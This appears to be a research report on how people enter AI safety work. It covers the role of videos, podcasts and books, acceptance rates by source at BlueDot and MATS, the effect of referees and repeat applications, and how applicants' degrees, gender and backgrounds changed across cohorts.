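80,000 Hours had not yet decided in September 2025 how to measure the programme's success. At the end of that year the video team still lacked good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed anyone's behaviour, and it wasn't sure what it wanted viewers to do next. The team guessed that an hour of viewing was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the organisation's website. On the highest estimate, the *AI 2027* video alone would be worth three times as much as all the reading people did on that site in 2024, and on the lowest, about 3% as much.

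Trazzi argues in *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* (2025) that viewing time is the wrong measure if the goal is to get people to act. One of his own clips had 1.4 million views on TikTok. About 217,000 people watched it to the end, and roughly 11,000 began following his account. Following the account only signs people up for more videos, and nobody has counted how many of the 11,000 went on to apply for anything.

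80,000 Hours spent heavily on social media adverts and YouTube sponsorships, but concluded in 2025 that these weren't attracting "particularly promising users" cheaply enough. It cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million. The adverts may still have brought in many people. But if 80,000 Hours is right, strong candidates are a small part of the audience that money can reach, and a channel's view count could greatly overstate its importance as an entry route.

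### Podcasts

The 80,000 Hours Podcast runs interviews of an hour or more with people who work in AI safety, and advises listeners on how to use their own careers. Its subscribers rose from about 32,000 in 2020 to 99,000 in 2024 and about 127,000 in late 2025, according to *Changes to the 80k podcast* (2025), an update from its team.

People spent about 375,000 hours on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024. That is less than four hours per subscriber in a year with 45 interviews, so many subscribers must rarely listen. Audio listening was mostly flat that year, and the growth came from video. By June 2025, YouTube accounted for 64% of time spent on the show, up from 20% in 2024. 80,000 Hours thinks its YouTube audience may be less engaged than the rest.

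The 80,000 Hours podcast has stronger evidence than any other podcast that it influenced careers. Among people in Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey who said 80,000 Hours had significantly influenced them, 45% cited the podcast as an important part of that influence. If this group is the 66 people who named 80,000 Hours among their top four influences, the podcast mattered to about 30 respondents, not far short of the 37 who named Yudkowsky's writing. If the group was larger, the podcast mattered to more people. In the 2024 EA Survey, the podcast scored about as well as the main effective altruism conferences when people were asked what had most helped them have an impact.

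Neither result is about first contact. 80,000 Hours describes the podcast as a way to keep its users "engaged and thinking about important topics", which suggests many listeners already know the organisation. The show's recent focus on AI may have made it less likely to reach newcomers. About 80% of its episodes are now meant to cover AI, and several people who replied to *Changes to the 80k podcast* said they used to recommend the show for its range of subjects but no longer do. One called it "a niche podcast for people who already think AI is very important" and couldn't imagine it making anyone want to work in AI. These critics are regulars on the Effective Altruism Forum, so their replies don't show what newcomers listen to.

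Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, on which he interviews AI researchers and other prominent thinkers, reaches a different audience. Chen wanted to include Patel in the comparison with Abramovitch because the show reaches important people, but Abramovitch thought very few episodes counted as AI safety. None of the 50 people Abramovitch questioned named Patel. However, Abramovitch had asked about AI safety YouTubers, and a programmer who first worried about AI after hearing one of Patel's interviews might well not think of him as one. Abramovitch also notes that the trading firm Jane Street advertises on the show to find potential traders. Safety organisations recruit from much the same group of young people who are good at mathematics, so Patel could matter more than this result suggests.

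The only substantial evidence about large general-interest shows is the EA Survey's finding about Sam Harris, which concerns effective altruism, not AI. Podcasts also became less common as a first contact with effective altruism in that survey's most recent cohorts, the opposite of what one would expect if the claim were true.

Podcast audiences are also easy to overstate. Abramovitch and Chen at first credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views. Trazzi pointed out that this was the total for the institute's whole YouTube channel. The podcast had about one million views, and three films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war had about 12 million. He added that some podcasts buy views through advertising, and that these episodes get very few likes, such as 50 on an episode with 20,000 views.

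### Books and scenarios

Books have a stronger record than videos of persuading people who later entered the field, but these are older books. Hobbhahn prepared for AI safety work after someone gave him *Superintelligence*, and Kidd credits *The Precipice* with convincing him. *Superintelligence* was also a *New York Times* bestseller and, according to Transformer, part of the motivation for founding OpenAI, so a popular book about AI risk can lead readers to build AI as well as to work on making it safe.

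The obvious successor is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with current techniques would lead to human extinction. It came out in September 2025, which is too recent to judge it as an entry route. Applications for MATS's summer 2026 cohort closed four months later, so a complete newcomer who read the book on publication could have taken an introductory course before applying, but would have had little time for the research projects that usually come before a full-time fellowship.

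The book may also lead readers to campaign against the development of superintelligence, as Soares and Yudkowsky do. Soares has toured to promote it. He and Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026, and the next month Soares spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Few of the readers who follow their example will appear in the records of research programmes. So far the campaign is small too. Transformer put the protest's attendance at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred.

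*AI 2027* is free to read online, but many people know it only through someone else's version, such as the AI in Context video or a BBC World Service film that did unusually well for the broadcaster. When asked where they first heard about AI safety, these viewers might truthfully answer "YouTube" or "the BBC", although the ideas came from the AI Futures Project. In early 2026, 80,000 Hours was also making a video about the Yudkowsky and Soares book, which will create the same confusion.

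Unlike those two works, the 80,000 Hours career guide is mainly careers advice. In its *Half-year update*, the organisation announced that Penguin Random House would publish a new edition in late May 2026, with two added chapters on AI, for sale in ordinary bookshops. 80,000 Hours also gave away almost 123,000 books between 2022 and 2024. When it released the previous edition in 2023, newsletter sign-ups in the first month were about three times those of the month before. A sign-up takes more commitment than a view but much less than an application.

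### Influence that programme records miss

Media may have more influence than programme records show. A student who first hears of AI risk from the *AI 2027* video and then gets a link to a course from a friend will probably write "a friend" on the application form. A friend may also be the one who recommends the video. Two people at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley where many safety researchers work, said it was the one thing they would recommend to a friend who wanted to understand AI risk. In that case both the friend and the video influence the newcomer, but a form that allows one answer will record only one of them.

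Media can also interest people in AI safety years before they apply to a programme. Computerphile's viewers are largely young people interested in science and technology, according to Abramovitch and Chen. A 16-year-old who saw Miles there in 2023 would now be about 19 and could be applying to programmes through a university group. Hobbhahn took seven years to get from *Superintelligence* to his first safety research. At that pace, people who first heard of AI risk from AI in Context in 2025 would begin their own research around 2032.

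This delay makes it unfair to compare the channels by how many careers each has produced so far. By the end of 2025, the first AI in Context video had more than two and a half times the estimated lifetime viewing of Miles's channel. Yet when Abramovitch asked in September, everyone thought of Miles first. AI in Context was only two months old then, and its viewers had barely had time to finish a course.

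The same gaps in the records hide the influence of rationalist writing, such as the Harry Potter novel that Nanda read at 14, so the gaps are no reason to favour either explanation.

### Who makes the media, and who pays

Many of these videos and podcasts come from the organisations that run the careers services and courses, or from people they fund. *Media channels* lists eight podcasts, including one each from 80,000 Hours, the Future of Life Institute, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum podcasts are readings of forum posts, so a listener who names the LessWrong podcast as a first contact has come through both a podcast and rationalist writing.

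Presenters often come from the community as well. Aric Floyd, who hosts AI in Context, had acted in film and television, but he came to AI safety through GiveWell, an online student summit that a friend found, community-building work at MIT and a workshop on AI risk that persuaded him the problem was serious. Effective altruists, including MacAskill, then encouraged him to make content for the public. Any viewers who enter the field through his YouTube videos will therefore also depend indirectly on the older route that brought him in.

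Much of the money comes from the same funders as the training programmes. Coefficient Giving had given Rational Animations about $2.8 million by Abramovitch and Chen's count. Miles received about $300,000 over three years from the Long-Term Future Fund, which also paid for Hobbhahn's early research. BlueDot Impact has begun to fund creators too. In July 2026 Li-Lian Ang wrote in its *AI safety comms work that I would be excited to see* that it had given them more than $200,000 in six months and wanted to triple that by the end of the year. One purpose she lists is helping safety organisations attract talent. These sums are small compared with the more than $150 million that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away in 2025, mostly for work on AI.

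New programmes train creators the way MATS trains researchers. The Frame Fellowship is an eight-week incubator for people who want to make videos about AI safety for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Trazzi has been a fellow. Mox's *The Creator Fellowship* describes a plan to pay 20 people to do similar work full-time for three months. People from the organisations also appear on each other's shows. Ang, for example, discussed how to build a workforce to protect people from AI risks on the Future of Life Institute Podcast. The notes to BlueDot's own career interviews link to its courses.

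Some of this media doesn't depend on grants. Abramovitch and Chen estimate that The Cognitive Revolution earned roughly $500,000 from sponsors and YouTube over two years, and Species also makes money from its videos. An audience large enough to attract advertisers is some evidence of interest beyond the community, but Abramovitch says The Cognitive Revolution also pays to promote its videos.

Independent journalism differs from all of these in who decides what to publish. A BBC producer can cover *AI 2027* because it makes a good story, and has no reason to care whether viewers change careers. 80,000 Hours made a video about the same scenario, and one of its stated aims was to get viewers to change careers. If both films bring in the same number of entrants, those who came through the BBC are a sign that public interest is drawing people in, while those who came through 80,000 Hours are the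 result of a recruitment campaign.

Funding complicates the distinction but doesn't remove it. Tarbell, one of the biggest recipients of grants from Bergal's team, pays for journalists to cover AI in established newsrooms. Their editors still decide what to publish, and a reporter who investigates a safety organisation may put readers off joining it. But if a newspaper reader later applies to MATS, the same funder could have paid for both the article and the fellowship, and the reader would have no way of knowing.

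## Which routes lead to admission

Programmes accept applicants from some sources at much higher rates than from others, so the people on a course can differ considerably from those who applied. The best evidence comes from BlueDot's March 2024 alignment course, which seems to be the only one with published acceptance rates by source.

### BlueDot's March 2024 course

Recommendations brought in 51% of applications to BlueDot and 60% of the people it accepted, so applicants with a recommendation were about 1.4 times as likely to get a place as those without one. Of all accepted participants, 20% came through the wider effective altruism community, 20% through what Jones calls generic referrals, and 15% through the website or advisers of 80,000 Hours. MATS, the policy research organisation GovAI, the Atlas Fellowship for teenagers, and the video-makers Rational Animations and Robert Miles together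 brought in the other 5% who came through recommendations.

Acceptance rates for individual sources differed by much more than a factor of 1.4.

| Source | Accepted | High-quality project | Highly engaged | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 63% | 30% | not given | not given |
| 80,000 Hours | 58% | 16% | not given | not given |
| Rational Animations | 15% | some | 45% | 9% |
| LinkedIn advertisements | 14% | none | 33% | 33% |
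| Search engines | about average | not given | not given | 7% |
| Whole course | not given | 12–14% | 30% | 17% |

Participants counted as highly engaged if they missed no more than one session. A high-quality project had to be new, well communicated and directly relevant to AI safety. Search engines supplied 8% of applications and 8% of accepted participants, so the acceptance rate for that route, which Jones doesn't give, must have been close to average.

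Some of these percentages are based on very few people. The two for Rational Animations could come from as few as 11 participants, of whom five were highly engaged and one dropped out. The two for LinkedIn could come from as few as three. Even if the groups were larger, one person more or less could have changed the percentages noticeably.

BlueDot's reviewers relied mostly on written answers to three open questions and did not score applicants on where they had heard of the course. Jones thinks the main weakness of borderline applications was a vague "path to impact", meaning an account of how the course would help the applicant reduce the risks. He suspects that BlueDot was more likely to accept people from 80,000 Hours and LessWrong because they shared its framing of AI safety and had already thought about their path. A BlueDot reviewer who had read about 1,000 applications for a different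 course, Technical AI Safety, found that most rejected applicants had misunderstood the course's purpose, lacked the technical background or failed to show enough commitment to making AI safer. Someone who had only just seen a video could easily misunderstand the purpose or fail to show commitment.

The later results give BlueDot's choices some support. The LessWrong readers it admitted were more than twice as likely as the average participant to produce a high-quality project. They should have done worse on the course if they had been weaker than other participants. Jones suggests that LessWrong attracts people who are used to doing small research projects and writing them up. However, BlueDot's staff judged both the applications and the projects, so people who shared the staff's view of the subject may have benefited both times.

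The result for Rational Animations is harder to interpret. The channel's viewers had the highest engagement rate of any source, but BlueDot had rejected 85% of those who applied, and a group chosen that strictly ought to do well. We can't tell from this how the next-best viewers would have done.

BlueDot's reviewers weren't very good at predicting who would do well. Participants they had marked "strong yes" were about as likely as the rest to produce a high-quality project (14% compared with 12%) or to be highly engaged (28% compared with 30%). Discussion leaders did identify more of the "strong yes" group as especially promising (11% compared with 5%). The comparison doesn't show how rejected applicants would have done, because it includes only people who were admitted. Jones looked up a few rejected applicants and found that some were seriously trying to enter AI safety or had already done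 so. He concluded that BlueDot probably should have accepted them.

### How acceptance rates change the mix

BlueDot accepted 15% of applicants who found it through Rational Animations videos and 63% of those who found it through LessWrong. At those rates, a course with 400 applicants from video and 100 from LessWrong would admit 60 from video and 63 from LessWrong. Video would account for 80% of applicants but 49% of the people admitted.

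The result depends heavily on the acceptance rate for applicants who came through video. If the course accepted 30% of them, 120 would get in and make up 66% of entrants.

People usually have to pass several selections on the way to a research career, so even a small advantage can compound. At BlueDot, a recommendation raised an applicant's chances by a factor of 1.4. If a part-time research programme and then a full-time fellowship favoured the same people by the same factor, they would be nearly three times as likely as others to get through all three. Such compounding would be another reason why surveys of established staff may understate newer sources.

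### Later results from BlueDot and other programmes

Jones made a preliminary estimate that BlueDot's spending on LinkedIn for the June 2024 course was at least ten times as cost-effective as in March. BlueDot then reported that applicants from LinkedIn had a higher acceptance rate than those from other sources and that reviewers had marked more of them "strong yes". Both explanations BlueDot offers concern differences between platforms, so the comparison may only be with the other places where it advertised, such as Twitter and Reddit. The course was still running, so there were no drop-out figures.

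For June, BlueDot aimed its LinkedIn adverts at six groups, including machine-learning professionals, software engineers with some machine-learning skills and people at particular AI companies. It chose not to target university students, whom it had targeted before. The March acceptance rate of 14% was therefore partly a result of who saw the adverts and how BlueDot wrote them. The same must be true of video, so a channel for engineers might send BlueDot much stronger applicants than Rational Animations did in one round.

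BlueDot also began to split the credit for each applicant between sources. If someone clicked a LinkedIn advert but had first heard of the course from a friend, BlueDot credited LinkedIn with 0.7 of an applicant. The 0.7 is a judgement, but splitting the credit takes both contacts into account.

ARENA, SPAR and Pivotal don't appear to have published anything similar. Pivotal gives only an overall acceptance rate, typically around 3%, and says similar programmes accept between 1% and 5% of applicants. yeedrag, a blogger who applied to several programmes, gives a rate of about 18% for one SPAR round in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025).

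The same post shows how much an individual contact can matter. SPAR first told yeedrag that every project had rejected the application. Two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag were surprised and got in touch, as there had apparently been a misunderstanding about how the selection worked. After a conversation with SPAR's organisers, yeedrag got a place. The mentors knew yeedrag only from the interviews, but an applicant without an interview would have had nobody to question the rejection. yeedrag also advises applying to about five projects, including some without famous mentors, because acceptance rates vary a lot between projects. Someone who knows past participants could get the same advice before applying.

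### References and repeat applications at MATS

MATS's analysis of its summer 2026 applications shows what correlated with success, measured mainly by whether at least one mentor ranked the applicant, which was the last step before an offer. The analysis doesn't cover where applicants had heard of the fellowship.

Applicants could name up to two referees. For MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, an AI system sorted the referees by type of employer.

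| At least one referee from | Applicants | Ranked by a mentor | Ranked, among people without such a referee |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% | 7.2% |
| Government or a policy organisation | 147 | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| Academic AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 7.1% |
| An AI or machine-learning company | 324 | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| Another industry | 296 | 4.4% | 9.2% |

Referees from AI safety organisations had the strongest association with success. (The write-up also claims that government references went with lower success, but its own table shows the opposite.)

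The raw comparison slightly exaggerates the advantage of having an AI safety referee. MATS collects references at the second stage, and 412 applicants had none on record, mostly because they had dropped out or failed earlier. Mentors ranked only three of them. Excluding these 412 raises the success rate of applicants without an AI safety referee from 7.2% to 8.9%. Applicants with one were still more than twice as likely to succeed.

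But 140 of the 189 people whom mentors ranked had no AI safety referee. References alone were also a weak predictor of the mentors' choices. Given two people who reached the mentors in the empirical track, one ranked and one not, someone who knew only the number and type of their referees could pick the ranked one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Someone using MATS's composite score, which combines research, technical and soft skills, could do so 68% of the time.

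People who had applied before also did better than first-timers. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors ranked 15.2% of the 567 returning applicants and 6.2% of the 1,633 first-timers. Returning applicants made up about a quarter of the pool but almost half of those ranked.

MATS attributes most of this gap to the early stages, in which language models screen applicants and grade their materials. Its figures for the empirical track show that those stages account for a large part of the gap, but that the mentors' choices contributed at least as much. About 49% of returning applicants reached the mentors, compared with 31% of first-timers, a ratio of 1.6. Among those who reached them, mentors ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers, a ratio of 1.8.

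It's unclear why the mentors preferred returning applicants. By that point the two groups had almost the same average composite score, 2.51 for returning applicants and 2.44 for first-timers. Some returning applicants may have found an AI safety referee since their last attempt, in which case the advantages of reapplying and of having such a referee overlap. MATS suggests that people who came close are more likely to try again, and that by their second attempt applicants have thought more about AI safety and know how to write a stronger application. MATS asked only whether people had applied before, not when or how far they had got, so it can't separate people who improved from people who were always strong.

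### Whether this favours people with contacts

These results could mean that AI safety favours people who already know someone in the field. A person who learned about AI risk from the news is unlikely to know anyone at an AI safety organisation who could act as a referee. At MATS, reviewers can see the references while ranking applicants, so a familiar name could influence them directly. Following the analysis's recommendation to draw reviewers' attention to AI safety referees would strengthen any such effect.

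People usually get a reference from an AI safety researcher by working with one, for instance on a SPAR project. The referee may therefore matter mainly as evidence of relevant experience, and MATS calls such a reference the easiest available sign that a person is "in the field". Mentor ratings from the previous cohort weakly support this interpretation. Fellows with an AI safety referee scored slightly higher, but MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that central review scores already captured the difference.

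MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* adds some evidence that simply having been around the community doesn't help applicants much. The number of kinds of AI safety activity they listed, such as courses and research programmes, barely predicted whether a mentor would rank them. Years of involvement predicted it slightly better. If social contact were what counted, applicants with many kinds of activity should have done clearly better, since they would have met more people.

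Relevant experience probably explains more of the reference effect than favouritism does. Newcomers are still at a disadvantage, because places to gain that experience are scarce too. MATS also favours relevant experience in its composite score. Research skills make up half of the score, and MATS multiplies them by 1.0 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to their chosen projects, by 0.85 if it is adjacent and by 0.6 if it is distant. If two applicants had identical marks, the one with distant experience would score 20% lower than the one with directly relevant experience. This seems a reasonable way to choose people for a 12-week project, but a chemist would need considerably higher marks than a machine-learning student to get the same score.

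MATS could test how much the names of referees' employers matter by hiding them from half of its mentors. If applicants with AI safety referees did equally well with both groups of mentors, the applicants' experience would be the likelier explanation for their success.

Views about AI risk also affect who gets through. MATS asked applicants to put a list of AI risks in order and scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched a reference order. Mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth of scores and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth, though most of this effect came before the mentor stage. It resembles the effect of shared framing that BlueDot suspected, but MATS selects this way on purpose, to find people who are working on AI safety for what it considers the right reasons. People who have read about AI risk on LessWrong or at 80,000 Hours are likely to know roughly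 which order the field would choose. Someone who became interested through news stories about lost jobs may not, even if they are equally willing to work on the risks MATS cares about.

### Employers and ways in for newcomers

Employers rely even more on personal knowledge of a candidate when they hire. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. It found that the strongest signal was having worked directly with a candidate or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, ahead of credentials, interviews and publications. A bad hire does employers a lot of harm, given the shortage of supervisors that Kidd described. Ordinary academic references carry little weight because, as one person said, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

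A fellowship can solve this problem for a newcomer, since the mentor becomes the trusted referee. Newcomers may well have a referral from inside the field by the time they get a technical job, however they first heard of AI risk. MATS has an interest in saying fellowships matter, but its explanation fits careers such as Hobbhahn's. Some employers would prefer four-week work trials, which would let them try out four or five times as many candidates. These trials could help people who are good at the work but don't know anyone in the field.

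Jobs outside technical research require less experience in AI safety. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reports that several of the leaders in 80,000 Hours' survey considered a BlueDot course or a fellowship enough background for talented people, or for those with one to three years of relevant skills. BlueDot Impact talked to more than ten hiring managers and likewise found that employers would accept a strong record from another field, though they wanted candidates who had engaged seriously enough with AI risk to explain why the work mattered to them. BlueDot also says employers treat its free course as a strong signal of motivation, but it has an interest in promoting the course.

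Of the research programmes, Anthropic's fellowship most explicitly welcomes newcomers. For the first cohort, which started in 2025, Anthropic was mainly looking for mid-career technical professionals and said it was "just as interested" in people new to the field as in those with some exposure to safety research, provided they showed exceptional technical ability and a genuine interest in safe AI. That cohort had only 10 to 15 places, and Kidd recalls an acceptance rate of about 2%, which would make the fellowship harder to get into than Pivotal.

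ML4Good (2026) asks bootcamp applicants for a little more prior involvement, but it accepts a BlueDot or university course, events with a local student group or some reading as a first step. A newcomer can do the reading without anyone's permission. The leaders Barnes surveyed also urged applicants to publish projects, blog posts or videos, because employers need to see that a person can do the work. Published work gives people without a well-known referee another way to show their ability, although someone at the programme or employer still has to look at it.

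## How the backgrounds of applicants and participants changed

MATS attracts a larger share of women than it did two years ago, and until early 2026 it also attracted a growing share of people with doctoral-level training. Programmes that once wanted mainly machine-learning researchers now also look for policy specialists, security engineers and people who work on biosecurity. It is much harder to say whether today's applicants differ from those before ChatGPT, because MATS's figures on applicants' education start with its summer 2024 cohort and its figures on gender start one cohort later. Other programmes have mostly described a few dozen participants at a time, in categories that change from one report to the next.

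### Degrees and subjects

MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* has the longest series on education. It covers people who completed an application.

| Cohort | Completed applications | Doctoral | Master's | Bachelor's | No college |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | 20% | 32% | 44% | 2% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 24% | 34% | 38% | 2% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 27% | 33% | 36% | 2% |
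| January 2026 | 1,296 | 28% | 36% | 35% | 2% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 8% | 32% | 35% | 0% |

MATS's own figures show that its applicants became more formally credentialed up to January 2026. The number at doctoral level rose from about 240 to about 360, while the number at bachelor's level fell from about 520 to about 450. MATS nevertheless concluded that applicants were slowly becoming less formally credentialed.

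The summer 2026 row is unreliable because its percentages add up to only 75%. The doctoral share would be 33% if everyone in the missing quarter was at doctoral level, or 11% if they resembled the rest. MATS introduced a new application form for that round, and the analysis may have missed one of the answers, such as a doctorate in progress. As noted earlier, the new process also makes the 2026 total hard to compare with earlier totals.

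MATS may itself have caused some of the rise in doctoral applicants. In 2023 Kidd wrote that about 10% of MATS fellows were postdoctoral researchers and that the program wanted more of them. After each of its next two cohorts, MATS repeated that it wanted to reach more experienced researchers and engineers.

The share of MATS fellows with a PhD shows no clear trend. According to MATS, 13% of its 60 fellows in summer 2023 had one. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report 10% of 63 fellows for the next cohort, about two people fewer. In January 2026 Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the figure was about 15%. MATS also surveyed 72 alumni of its first four cohorts, which ran from 2021 to 2023, and found that 20% had a PhD, but some of them may have finished it after the fellowship.

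MATS fellows without a bachelor's degree may have become more common. They made up 12% of the summer 2023 cohort and, by Kidd's account, about 20% of recent fellows. He put the median age at 27, the youngest fellow at 18 and the oldest between 55 and 60. MATS seems to have taken on more people early in their education while still taking those who are much further along, though Kidd was quoting round numbers from memory.

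No programme seems to have published comparable figures on what its participants studied. Anthropic says it has had successful fellows from physics, mathematics, computer science and cybersecurity, but doesn't say how many came from each.

### Students and professionals

The share of students can change a lot between cohorts. At MATS it rose from 30% in summer 2023 to 48% the following winter, even though students are usually free in summer. MATS later concluded that the proportion of applicants enrolled at a university has stayed fairly stable since then, but it misread its figures on degrees in the same analysis.

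ARENA, the machine-learning bootcamp, has moved towards younger participants. Of the 33 people in its fourth round, in 2024, ten had worked as software engineers at top companies for more than four years, according to ARENA. Of the 27 in its sixth round, in September 2025, only six had at least one year's professional experience as software engineers. The sixth round also included four undergraduates, up from one among the 28 people in the fifth. ARENA attributes this to undergraduates doing exceptionally well in its selection process, and says it had noticed more and more young applicants with impressive technical skills. That would be a change in who applies, but three more undergraduates, chosen from about 280 applications, are weak evidence of it.

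BlueDot moved in the other direction because Jones's analysis of its March 2024 alignment course found large differences in participation by career stage. Professionals attended an average of 7.6 sessions and missed 1.8. Undergraduates attended 5.9 and missed 3.2, and they made a disproportionate number of requests to switch groups, which staff had to handle by hand. The few school pupils attended 4.5 and missed 3.4, even though BlueDot had set a very high bar for them and tried to select for commitment.

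Jones suggests that professionals have more regular hours than students, and that someone who takes an online course on top of a job may be unusually serious about it. People who never turned up also account for much of the gap in attendance. Without them, professionals averaged 8.5 sessions and undergraduates 7.6, a difference of 0.9 sessions rather than 1.7.

Attendance and output didn't go together. Doctoral students were the most likely to produce a high-quality project (27%), and postdocs and professors were the least likely (6%). Senior people may have had less reason to do one. Some of the strongest participants told BlueDot they were already doing similar work in their jobs, and others were too busy. The project results are therefore a reasonable guide to which students will produce research on a course, but not to how much a professor could contribute to the field.

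For the next round, Jones planned to start prioritising doctoral students, keep prioritising professionals, and give undergraduates less priority. School pupils would have to show more commitment to get a place. BlueDot had already slightly favoured professionals in March, and by June it had stopped targeting university students with its LinkedIn adverts.

More professionals in a later BlueDot course would therefore be weak evidence that more professionals had become interested in AI safety. BlueDot might have advertised to them, preferred their applications, or done both. To separate these effects, we would need the career stages of all applicants in each round, as well as of those admitted.

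Selection could do less to change the mix of participants in the earliest courses. In summer 2021 EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group, ran the course that later became BlueDot's. It expected about 50 applications, received around 260 and accepted 168. Because it accepted almost two-thirds of applicants, its participants can't have differed very much from the applicants as a whole. MATS made offers to about one in 17 applicants for summer 2026, so it can choose almost any mix of students and professionals.

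### Gender, ethnicity and country

The clearest trend in these records is the rising share of women among MATS applicants. The table is based on MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, which counts applicants whose gender is known. The last column covers applicants who met the mentors' standard, which MATS estimated from other data for the first two cohorts.

| Cohort | Men | Women | Non-binary | Women among applicants | Women among those who met the standard |
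|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 377 | 126 | 14 | 24% | 30% |
| Summer 2025 | 597 | 228 | 20 | 27% | 21% |
| January 2026 | 484 | 205 | 11 | 29% | 31% |
| Summer 2026 | 918 | 430 | 25 | 31% | 28% |

Women's share of applicants rose in every round. Their share of the people who met the standard rose and fell with no clear trend, which is unsurprising given that only 12 to 30 women met it in each cohort. Across all four cohorts, 7.8% of women and 8.2% of men met the standard, so there is no sign that MATS's selection favoured either. The move to central and partly anonymous review in summer 2026 made no visible difference.

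About two in five completed applications have no recorded gender. If women became more willing to answer the question between 2024 and 2026, or men less willing, part of the rise isn't real. A steady rise over four rounds still makes a real increase the likelier explanation. (MATS says the share of non-binary applicants grew too, but it fell from 2.7% to 1.8%.)

The best figure on gender from before ChatGPT comes from *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, which describes a summer course whose students were 78% men and 19% women. Most were undergraduates, so the 19% isn't directly comparable with the MATS figures. But it fits the impression of a participant in the 2021 course, who said its guest talks made clear how few women worked in AI safety.

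The data on ethnicity aren't good enough to track changes over time. MATS collected no demographic data for summer 2024, many answers on race are missing for January 2026, and most groups are too small to compare across cohorts.

Figures on participants' countries are just as limited. Most participants in the 2021 course lived outside Britain, and MATS says about half of its fellows are international, but neither programme has published a comparable figure for another period. ARENA's 27 participants in September 2025 came from Europe, the United States, Israel, Kenya, Argentina, the Philippines and South Korea.

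BlueDot has some evidence that a participant's country affects how well they do. In March 2024, 94% of its strong participants came from countries where average income per person exceeds $20,000, compared with 81% of the others. Jones counted people as strong if their application was outstanding, they produced a high-quality project or their discussion leader singled them out. He suggests that people in richer countries may have a better education, more time and money for a project, or a better internet connection. BlueDot decided not to consider country, partly because it seemed unfair. But Jones also planned to use writing quality to decide borderline cases, which could disadvantage people who had a weaker education or write in a second language.

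### Ties to effective altruism and knowledge of AI safety

Almost everyone who took an AI safety course in 2021 or 2022 probably had some connection to the existing community. EA Cambridge promoted its course through AI safety and effective altruism mailing lists and Slack channels. On the ML Safety Scholars course, 90% of students had already had some interaction with AI safety or effective altruism. Two-thirds had read a book on AI safety, and 29% had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group.

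No programme appears to have asked the same question since, so we don't know how that 90% has changed. The question also combined effective altruism with AI safety, so a student who had only watched a video about alignment might have said yes. The nearest later figures are on how participants heard about a course. In BlueDot's March 2024 course, about a third had heard of it through the effective altruism community or 80,000 Hours. Some of the other two-thirds may also have had ties to the community, since "a friend told me" could describe a friend from a student group.

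ARENA provides little evidence about newcomers from outside the community, because it doesn't try to reach them. In 2025 it still advertised mainly on the 80,000 Hours job board, in AI safety Slack channels and to its own mailing list, so that most applicants would already know something about the subject.

*BlueDot Impact's 2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that 18 participants, about 5% of the course's 2022 cohort, were already working on AI safety when they started.

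MATS seems to ask for less prior knowledge of AI safety than it used to. For winter 2023–24, it said its ideal applicant would know as much about the field as someone who had completed the introductory alignment course and would have postgraduate-level research experience, though it encouraged others to apply. In January 2026, Kidd said selection didn't put much emphasis on broad knowledge of the field, mostly because mentors didn't necessarily want it. He still recommended taking a BlueDot course, mainly so fellows would understand how their project fitted into the field.

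MATS asked its summer 2026 applicants about their earlier involvement in AI safety, but the answers are hard to use. Only 1,235 of the 2,203 gave a length of time that MATS could analyse. The rest may have had no involvement, skipped the question or written something the software couldn't read. A fault in the form also meant that applicants who said they had been in a research programme got the follow-up questions about courses, while those who said they had taken a course got the ones about research programmes. MATS therefore can't reliably tell how many applicants had taken a BlueDot course, for example. About a quarter had applied to MATS before, so at least that many weren't new to the field.

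### How new tracks changed who is suitable

MATS used to be mainly a programme for technical researchers. In winter 2023–24, 52% of fellows' presentations were about interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Rocket and colleagues planned to reduce that share and support mentors in AI governance. By summer 2026, MATS had five tracks, and many people applied to more than one.

| Track | Applicants | Share of all 2,203 applicants | Offers |
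|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | 1,683 | 76% | 107 |
| Theory | 687 | 31% | 36 |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 20% | 17 |
| Technical governance | 373 | 17% | 20 |
| Computing infrastructure | 277 | 13% | 6 |

MATS made 126 offers, but the rows add up to 186 because someone who chose both empirical research and theory is counted in both. Some of the 17 people with offers in the policy row may therefore have gone on to do empirical research.

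By our calculation, the 520 applicants with no interest in empirical research received 19 offers, or 3.7%, compared with 6.4% for everyone who chose the empirical track. So the other tracks have opened MATS to people who don't want to do machine-learning experiments, but about 85% of offers still go to people who do.

The criteria differ too. According to MATS's *10.0 process & design questions*, analytical communication had the role in the policy assessment that technical skill had in the empirical one. A civil servant who explains complicated trade-offs clearly but can't program would have little chance in the empirical track but could do well in the policy track.

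For autumn 2026, MATS added a biosecurity track and another for people who want to found organisations or help the field grow. It also invited policy professionals with experience in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. BlueDot Impact reports that in 2023 it ran a trial course on pandemics for 100 professionals in medicine, public health and synthetic biology, though the course was about biosecurity and most participants may never have moved into AI safety.

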